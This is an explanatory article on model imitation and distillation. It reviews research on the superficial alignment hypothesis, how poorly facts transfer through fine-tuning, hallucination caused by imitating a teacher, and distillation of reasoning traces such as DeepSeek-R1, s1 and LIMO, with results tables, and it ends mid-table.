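On GSM8K, the maths model answered 46.5% of the questions correctly and the LIMA model 14.7%, but GPT-4o preferred the maths model's answer in only about 3 of 1,319 comparisons. On at least 31.8% of the questions (46.5 − 14.7), the maths model must have been right and the LIMA model wrong. The LIMA model won all but 15.6% of the comparisons, so GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions. The maths model's terse sub-questions probably looked worse than a friendly explanation. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the two-step questions, and newer judges would probably do better on the maths too.

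Like the LIMA model, a student trained on a teacher's general conversations may win comparisons while getting most maths problems wrong.

### Facts from after the training data

Raghavendra's team also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge that pretraining couldn't have supplied. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One was about the event itself, such as which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, and the other required a further step, such as who that artist's father is.

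They compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned on older two-step questions. Each model received the new facts either through further fine-tuning or in the prompt. The two-step questions are the better test because the fine-tuning data included the direct questions with their answers.

| Accuracy on two-step questions | Base model | Already trained on older two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
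| Without the new facts | 12% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the new facts | 37% | 55% |
| With the relevant fact in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the facts improved both models, so knowledge doesn't come entirely from pretraining. This isn't a serious problem for the original hypothesis, that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, but it rules out the stricter version some people took from it.

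Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training a model to reason helps it absorb new facts, but the table supports this less well. Fine-tuning on the facts raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-trained model's by 28, and a 3-point difference means very little with only 100 questions. The reasoning training mostly gave the second model a higher starting score. It made a clear difference when the fact was in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the reasoning-trained model gained 44, so it seems to have taught the model to use information in the prompt.

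Teaching a student model 100 facts by stating each one is also very different from giving it ChatGPT's general knowledge. Such teaching shows that a student can learn a fact from a teacher's text, but only if the text contains that fact.

### What the last layer can recover

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines "superficial" by where in the model a change happens. A language model's earlier layers combine information from different words into a list of numbers, and its output layer multiplies those numbers by a matrix to score every possible next token. Retraining only this matrix can change which tokens score highest, but not how the earlier layers relate one part of a problem to another.

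The researchers took a base model and its developer's aligned version, and froze everything in the base model except the output layer. They gave both models the same text and trained the output layer to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities. They counted whatever this training recovered as superficial and the rest as deeper knowledge.

The table shows the share of the difference between the base and aligned models that the new output layer recovered. In the safety column, the difference is in the percentage of harmful requests that received the most harmful kind of response.

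| Model | Safety | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama-2 13B | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 74% | 38% |

For Llama-2 7B, the rate of the most harmful responses fell from 66% to zero, the same as in the aligned model. Its maths score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the aligned model. On average, the two Llama models recovered 58% of the maths gain and 78% of the truthfulness gain, which are the paper's headline figures. Mistral and Qwen recovered much less of the maths gain.

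Llama with the new output layer still made mistakes on two maths problems. In the first, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for a total of $694. Untuned Llama added the three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new output layer, it planned the solution properly and got the three subtotals right, but then wrote $204 + $160 + $330 = $894. The aligned model wrote the correct sum. In the second problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model with the new output layer counted only one session and answered 180 metres instead of 540.

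The researchers also transferred a version of this change to a larger model. They fitted a rule to Llama-2 7B that adjusts token scores using only the scores of the base model's most likely tokens. The same rule raised Llama-2 13B's maths score from 6.6% to 16.8%, a bigger gain than it produced in the 7B model. Apparently the extra ability was already in the 13B model, and the rule added only the style.

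The method may not separate style from skill cleanly. It trained the output layer on about 1,000 GSM8K questions, so some of the maths gain may come from practice on that kind of problem. The TruthfulQA test had only 100 questions, so the difference between 94% and 67% is rather uncertain. The output layer is also large, with about 131 million weights (roughly 260 megabytes) in Llama-2 7B, so a change can be superficial by this definition and still contain a lot of information.

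The safety result helps explain why the Berkeley students became less toxic without training aimed at safety. Refusing a harmful request seems to require only a change in which words the model is likely to produce. However, training Llama-2 7B on LIMA's examples, which contain few refusals, raised its rate of the most harmful responses from 66% to 84%. Even if refusal is easy to learn, a student probably needs examples of it from the teacher.

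### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. They define a task *T* as a set of possible inputs, such as maths problems, with a rule for scoring the outputs. For a target score δ, they define two quantities:

```
C(T_δ)     = min { len(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }
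C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }
```

*P* is a computer program, len(*P*) is its length in bits, and θ stands for a model's weights. C(T_δ), the task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score on its own. For maths word problems this is presumably enormous, because the program has to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can use the model's weights, which don't count toward its length.

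The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small when the model is pretrained.

Nobody can calculate either quantity exactly, because no general method can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Each measurement is therefore an upper bound, set by the length of a program that reaches the target score, and finding a shorter one would lower it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't estimate C(T_δ), because that would require finding a short program that solves the task without a language model.

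The search covered short programs that contained either a prompt with a few examples, training data and the code to fine-tune on it, or the finished changes to the weights. Standard Python libraries did not count toward a program's length.

They also used the model to compress any text in the program. A token that the model gives probability *p* then takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is the training loss converted to bits, so text that the model already gives high probability takes almost no space.

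### From 545 bytes to six gigabytes

On GSM8K, the untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 90 words of plain English) was enough to bring Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%.

Most of those bytes are probably ordinary code. The script for the prompting methods is 3,704 bits. If the program was a prompt, as the shortest ones generally were, that leaves 654 bits, or 82 bytes, for the compressed examples. That is too little to teach a model English and multi-step arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must have had nearly all of this ability already.

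The same model gained another 6 points, reaching 78.4%, with a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long. The largest programs did not improve substantially on that.

For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the maths score kept rising until about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just over 6 gigabytes, when it reached 58.4%. The contrast with 545 bytes is partly misleading, because it compares a good score from a large model with the best score the team could get from a small one.

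The 6 gigabytes are also a very loose upper bound. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program is essentially a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The compressed training data took up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, less than 4 megabytes. In principle, a program more than a thousand times shorter could contain that data and repeat the fine-tuning to recreate the same weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar argument against a method that compresses fine-tuned weights to one bit each, since even the compressed weights take up far more space than the data.

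The team then repeated the measurements on models that their developers had already post-trained. The pretrained version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best maths score. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) made little difference. The paper concludes that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

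However, the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. A short prompt might be enough only because the weights already contained the information that a longer program would have supplied. Vergara-Browne's team acknowledged this and added two other tasks to separate the effects, but the maths and instruction-following results are still harder to interpret.

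Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%, a level none of the programs reached with the pretrained model. Post-training therefore seems to have done more than make existing capability easier to access. But the post-trained model had also been through an intermediate stage of training on 3.2 trillion tokens, so supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain.

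### Replies to the earlier tests

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the rising scores in the 2024 study don't refute the hypothesis. Their definition includes the target score, so reaching 72% can take very little information even if reaching 95% takes a great deal. They agree that a few examples usually aren't enough for a model to reach its best score.

This resolves the apparent contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to test. They set no limit on how long a "small" program can be or how low a "high" score can be, because they see no principled way to choose one. Someone who thinks 72% is a poor score on school maths could accept every measurement and still reject the hypothesis.

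Their reply to the output-layer test is more substantial. When they retrained only Olmo3-7B's output layer, the resulting programs were long and scored badly on GSM8K, while much shorter programs of other kinds scored higher. The base model may therefore already have had the maths ability that retraining the output layer fails to recover, and a different method could have brought it out. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single matrix can express.

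But the answer may depend on the model. In the output-layer study, Llama-2 7B scored 4.9% on GSM8K with the URIAL prompt and 14.0% with the new output layer. A short prompt works much better on Olmo3, perhaps because newer pretraining data contains more worked maths.

### How a little information can bring a large gain

A large improvement in a score doesn't always require much information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* offers a way to calculate how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning:

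```
EDL = Σ (loss on each new example − final loss on test examples)
```

The sum covers the first pass through the training data and measures each example's loss just before the model trains on it. Suppose two models both need 10 bits to encode a typical answer before training and 2 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to 2 bits after 50 examples, so it absorbs 50 × 8 = 400 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 examples and absorbs about 4,000 bits, so it had to learn ten times as much to reach the same test loss.

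Elicitation would produce this quick improvement, because a model needs only a few examples to learn which of its existing abilities to use. The paper warns that learning a format also produces rapid early progress, so it recommends scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, found a similar separation in practice. They compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning as far as they could while keeping a fixed share of the improvement. The compressed changes were larger when the training data had more distinct content, but the size of the improvement didn't determine how large they were.

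Training very few parameters can also have large effects. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

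In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, to raise the GSM8K score of Alibaba's instruction-tuned 7B Qwen model from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters raised it only to 83%. Another table in the paper uses a different team's baseline of 88.2% for the model before this training, so the 15-point gain may depend a lot on the test setup. The gains were clearer on harder competition problems, such as a rise from 30.0% to 54.5% on one set.

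Imitators use supervised fine-tuning, which weights every token of an answer equally, whether or not it affects correctness. Reinforcement learning provides at most one bit of information per answer, but that bit is whether the answer was right. Morris and colleagues suggest that this difference is why supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong because post-training does far more than change a model's style. This is compatible with the 545-byte result. If post-training takes a model from failing most school maths problems to solving most of them, that matters a lot to users, even if the ability came from pretraining.

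Copying a stronger model can still go beyond elicitation. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the fine-tuning loss doesn't limit where the answers come from. If a teacher's solutions use steps the base model would almost never produce, even in a very large number of attempts, training on them can give the student abilities it couldn't otherwise reach. None of the three tests of the hypothesis measured this directly, because none compared the same student with and without a stronger teacher's solutions.

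One short example can show a model which method to use on thousands of maths problems, but learning one person's birthplace doesn't help it with anyone else's. A student that has to learn the birthplaces of 10,000 people, each born in one of 1,000 equally likely towns, needs about 10 bits per person, or 100,000 bits in total. That is only 12.5 kilobytes, but the teacher's text has to state all 10,000 birthplaces.

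## Why factual knowledge transfers poorly

An imitation dataset contains very few of the facts its teacher could supply, and training on those few can do harm, because a student with no basis for predicting the teacher's answers may learn to produce answers of that kind without knowing the facts behind them.

### How imitation teaches guessing

Suppose a teacher model can recall the birthdays of thousands of minor scientists and the student model can't recall any. The student is trained on 1,000 exchanges in which a user asks for a scientist's birthday and the teacher gives a date.

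Before training, the student spreads its probability over many replies, including "I don't know". All 1,000 of the teacher's answers are dates, so training pushes the probability of a date close to 1. The student then also answers with a date when asked about new scientists, because that pattern is the same in every example. The particular dates it was trained on don't help it pick the right one for a new scientist, so it can do no better than spread its probability over the 365 possible dates.

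The student has learned to answer with a date, but for new scientists it has to guess which one. If asked about 1,000 of them, it will name a date every time and get about three right. It would make no errors if it declined to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays for the same reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

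Leo Gao described the general problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post about training models on human demonstrations. The student's probability for an answer is:

```
P(answer) = Σ_h P(h) × P(answer | h)
```

Here *h* is what the demonstrator knew and the student doesn't, such as the birthday. A student that matches these probabilities in effect draws a birthday from its own guesses, then answers as confidently as someone who had looked it up. Gao points out that nothing in the answer marks it as a guess.

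OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied the argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. His example, as The Decoder reported, was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Fine-tuning on the answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer correctly if the base model has already learned that fact, but to answer without knowing if it hasn't. Schulman predicted that small models trained by Alpaca's method would hallucinate more, stating more falsehoods as fact.

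In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg sets out the argument that imitating a teacher model can train a student to answer questions it doesn't know the answer to. He adds that the student may also decline questions it could have answered, because the "I don't know" it copies reflects gaps in the teacher's knowledge.

Suppose the teacher declines to give a birthday for 30 of 100 scientists, and the student can give 20 of the 100 birthdays correctly. If the student can't predict which scientists the teacher declines for, it will learn to decline about 30% of the time. It will then withhold about 6 of the 20 birthdays it could give correctly and invent about 56 of the other 80. In practice, a student could learn to decline for obscure people, but it would still use the teacher's threshold for obscurity.

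One reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. However, that result came from tasks such as summarising a supplied text. Goldberg's argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory, and he expects supervised training to work well when the text is supplied.

Base models guess even before imitation training, which can make the problem worse. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities must get some arbitrary facts wrong. Under their assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, the base model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

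### Known and unknown facts

To test whether fine-tuning a model on new facts does harm, researchers first have to find out which facts are new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did this for PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples. From each prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

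| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer in 170 | 36% |

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When it reached its best score on questions held out from training, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples.

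By then the model had also lost some of its earlier knowledge. The table shows accuracy on test questions that were not in the training data.

| Training data | Highly known test facts, best point | After 50 passes | Unknown test facts, best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Maybe known only | 98.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

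Memorising unknown facts cost the model over 40% of the answers it had given reliably. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fits the overall test accuracy well:

```
accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples)
                − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)
```

When half of a dataset is known and half is unknown, learning the unknown half lowers predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

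This loss may be small for most imitation models, because developers usually make only a few passes through the data. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples hardly changed the score. But stopping early doesn't prevent guessing. At that point the model trained on the half-and-half dataset still answered every question and got 57% of them wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues also question the claim that fine-tuning teaches only format. Training on "maybe known" facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" ones. The two datasets had the same format, so the choice of facts affected how well the model used what it already knew.

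### Guessing and forgetting have different causes

Later experiments suggest that the loss of old facts has little to do with learning to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data didn't include the unknown facts.

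They then taught the model which countries made-up places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model can't have known either kind of fact, so if the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both should have lowered accuracy about equally. After a million facts, the realistic names had lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. New facts apparently interfere with stored facts about similar names.

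This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman. He also predicts how a model responds to questions it could never answer, and the test covered only questions the model had once been able to answer.

The same team tested real imitation data by training the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the best level in any of their runs. Training on ordinary imitation data therefore causes some forgetting, but a fairly modest amount.

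The harm from fine-tuning on new facts depends on how they are mixed with known facts, as well as on how many there are. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught a model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example of one type, such as birth years, was about an unfamiliar person, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A small number of unknown facts did much more harm when the data contained no known facts of the same type.

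### Fitting the answers to the student

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested guessing more directly, using 3,468 conversations with human-written answers. They split each answer into separate claims and questioned the base model, Qwen3 4B, to see which it could recall. It recalled 79% of the claims that required knowledge.

They then built three training sets that differed in which of these claims the answers kept. Every set had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and 302 with refusals. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and automatically checked the biographies' claims against Wikipedia.

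| Known share of the claims in training | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models contained the same number of refusals, but only the first model refused often. Its data paired refusals with questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, and answers with facts it could recall, so it could learn when to refuse. In the other sets, the answers also contained facts the student lacked, which weakened the link between refusing and not knowing. This is close to what Gao and Schulman would predict. However, the first model also gave far fewer correct claims and refused some questions it could have answered.

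A simpler fix is to replace the training answers that the model doesn't already know with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this in their half-and-half dataset, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without the replacement. An imitator can also use this method, but must test the student to decide which answers to replace, because the teacher's refusals don't indicate what the student doesn't know.

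Other methods try to reduce forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the probabilities it had given after its first pass through the known facts. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. With the Alpaca data, the same method left accuracy on known facts at 85.2%, above its starting level. Dang and colleagues found that the order of the data also helps. A model trained on unknown facts recovered most of its accuracy when the last 20% of its training data were known facts. Mixing the same examples together worked less well.

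Gao and Goldberg both suggest reinforcement learning, which can penalise a wrong guess, but its effect depends on how answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and declining scores nothing, so a model trained to maximise its score should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average, so declining is better.

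### What it takes to store a fact

None of these repairs gives a student the facts it lacks. The training data usually has to state each missing fact many times before the student learns it. Gekhman's model had learned few of the unknown facts after 5 to 10 passes. In Dang's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned most such facts within 20 passes. The Berkeley study trained its students on each conversation once, and most of the facts in a conversation probably appeared in few others.

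A model may not learn a fact that its training text rarely states, even if the text often mentions the subject. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested about 200 models on obscure facts and compared questions about names with questions about founding years. For the 39 best-known institutions and places, the models got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the years. Text about a famous bridge nearly always names it but seldom mentions when it opened.

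The student's size also limits how much factual knowledge it can take on. Li cites earlier measurements that a model can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which is plenty for 10,000 birthplaces at about 10 bits each. But the same weights also have to store language and skills, which leaves much less room for everything a far larger teacher knows.

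Li found that scores rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters across 93 open models. On the fitted line, a 7-billion-parameter model scores about 38%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The scores probably fit the line more closely than they should, because Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

Newer models did not recall noticeably more facts than older models of the same size. Li's 100 dated models were released between September 2023 and June 2026, and at a fixed size their factual recall scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, which could be chance. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Training on text from stronger models became common over this period. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, but whatever made small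 models better at science questions did little for their recall of obscure facts.

### When facts do transfer

A student model can learn new facts from text that covers them thoroughly. Kaplan's model learned all one million made-up places, and in an earlier test a model learned news from after its pretraining data ended. Dang and colleagues wrote 50 wordings of each biography for the people their model was meant to know well, then continued pretraining on them. They chose 50 to make sure the model learned the facts, so fewer might be enough.

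An imitator could have the teacher restate each fact in many wordings, but this would take a lot of text. A million facts in 50 wordings of 20 tokens each come to a billion tokens, almost seven times the largest dataset in the Berkeley study. The imitator would also have to choose which million facts to ask for and check the answers, because the imitating model would learn the teacher's repeated mistakes too.

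## Imitating explanations and written reasoning

Because one method can solve thousands of problems, a teacher's worked solutions might transfer better than its facts do.

Written steps also make each prediction easier. If the teacher answers the bakery question with only "369", the student has to do the whole calculation before it writes anything. If the teacher writes "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369", the student can predict each result from the text just before it. After training, it can break new problems into steps of similar size.

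### Orca's explained answers

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft published *Orca* in June 2023, less than two weeks after the Berkeley study. The Berkeley team had argued that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous dataset and far more varied, higher-quality data than anyone had. The Orca team replied that both were attainable.

The questions came from Flan, the collection of older language tasks that also appears in Wang's comparison. Two proprietary models served as teachers, with ChatGPT answering 5 million questions and GPT-4 answering 1 million. Each prompt began with one of 16 general instructions, many of which asked for an explanation, for example by telling the model to reason step by step or to answer as if to a five-year-old. The student, LLaMA 13B, trained first on ChatGPT's answers and then on GPT-4's.

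The team tested Orca on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles and language tasks, and on AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the SAT.

| Test | Vicuna 13B | Orca 13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval, average | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |
| SAT English (part of AGIEval) | 44.2 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 88.8 |
| SAT maths (part of AGIEval) | 28.6 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 64.6 |

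Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard and matched ChatGPT's, although it scored about 18 points below GPT-4. It closed 88% of the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT on SAT English, where the passage supplies most of the facts, but only 26% on SAT maths, where its score of 32.3 wasn't far above the 25 or so expected from guessing.

The effect of the explanations is harder to isolate because Orca also had different questions and far more data than Vicuna, which learned from about 70,000 conversations. Flan's questions resemble exam questions more than ShareGPT chats do, and in Wang's comparison, training LLaMA 13B on Flan with human answers raised its MMLU score by 8 points. Quantity also seems to have mattered. A student trained only on GPT-4's million answers averaged about 37 on AGIEval, compared with 41.7 for one trained first on ChatGPT's 5 million answers and then on GPT-4's.

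Orca is still good evidence that broad imitation can raise scores on tests with checkable answers. This doesn't really contradict the Berkeley team's view that such gains would require an enormous dataset, since Orca's dataset was dozens of times larger than theirs.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Orca's explanations were mostly a few sentences or paragraphs long. From late 2024, developers released models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In this reasoning, the models check results, find mistakes and try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one of these models and then trained several smaller ones to imitate it.

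DeepSeek started with reinforcement learning on its own base model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer and the required layout. DeepSeek did not tell the model how to reason. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. To produce R1, DeepSeek then added further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because this first version mixed languages and was hard to read.

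DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples to teach the smaller models. About 600,000 were reasoning problems and 200,000 covered other tasks such as writing and role-play, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning to train the smaller models, which were four Qwen and two Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, R1, but the smaller models learned only from R1's text.

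| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition maths (AIME), but 16 points lower on science questions (GPQA). The 7B student scored six times as high as GPT-4o on maths and about the same on science. GPQA needs more specialist facts than AIME, so the weaker science results fit the earlier evidence that facts transfer poorly. The 7B student also started from a version of Qwen specialised in maths, which probably helped it on AIME.

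A student model might have reached the same level through reinforcement learning, without imitating a teacher. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained the 32B Qwen base model this way for more than 10,000 steps on maths, programming and science problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
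| Fine-tuning on R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Copying R1 worked better than reinforcement learning on all four tests, and the difference was largest on the hardest maths. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn only from good solutions it happens to find, whereas the student learned from solutions found by a 671-billion-parameter model. Copying therefore takes little compute only for someone who already has access to a strong teacher. DeepSeek notes that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

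Smaller models had more trouble finding good solutions on their own. In DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7B and a 16B model, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. A later run on a 7B maths model worked, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own tuned version of that model. DeepSeek chose the model because it was released before OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, so its pretraining data couldn't have included traces from such models.

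### About a thousand traces

DeepSeek's student models trained on 800,000 samples, but several groups soon got large gains from about a thousand. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a proprietary teacher, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, whose API returned the reasoning trace along with the answer.

The researchers collected the teacher's reasoning traces for about 59,000 questions, then discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could answer. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers had already post-trained. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the teacher.

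The team also made the student reason for longer. When it was about to stop, they blocked the token that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the student had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it recounted and found three. Adding "Wait" raised the AIME score from 15 of 30 problems to 17 (56.7%). The gains stopped after about six repetitions, and too many could send the model into loops.

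Only 53.6% of the Gemini traces reached the right answer. Muennighoff's team kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process. In a later version of the dataset, 63.0% of the traces were correct.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1 also used, on 817 hard problems selected from a pool of tens of millions. The solutions came from people and from open-weight models, including R1, R1's 32B student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself. Fine-tuning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. It also improved results on exams in Chinese, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. On problems from a 2024 Chinese maths league, the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

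By contrast, training the same model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a public dataset lowered its AIME score to 6.5%. Those solutions were much shorter than the long traces and contained little checking, so plain worked steps apparently don't have the same effect, at least on a model that already solves problems step by step.

The two teams reported different scores for the same Qwen model before training, 26.7% and 16.5%. Muennighoff's team ran the 30 problems once, always taking the most probable token, while the LIMO team averaged 16 random samples. A ten-point difference is only three problems, so comparing the two gains means little.

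Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had another drawback as a test of what a few traces can do, because its developers had probably already used reinforcement learning on it. Hu, Lu and colleagues therefore used the 32B base model in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Findings of ACL 2026). R1 answered each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, and the team trained the base model on every answer, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), reports the experiments in detail.

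They compared the student with three models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model. The table shows the best of the three on each test.

| Average accuracy, one attempt | Base model | Best of three RL models | Student trained on 920 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
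| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 |

HMMT is another difficult school competition. The 2025 contests took place after both Qwen2.5 and R1 were released, so neither student nor teacher can have memorised those problems. The reinforcement learning models had trained on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, but without a stronger model's solutions to copy. As with DeepSeek's comparison, the small number of examples doesn't include the extensive training needed to produce R1.

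Most of these students learned from teachers with open weights:

| Student (all Qwen2.5-32B) | Training examples | Teacher | AIME 2024, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | R1, DeepSeek's own model | 16.8 | 72.6 |
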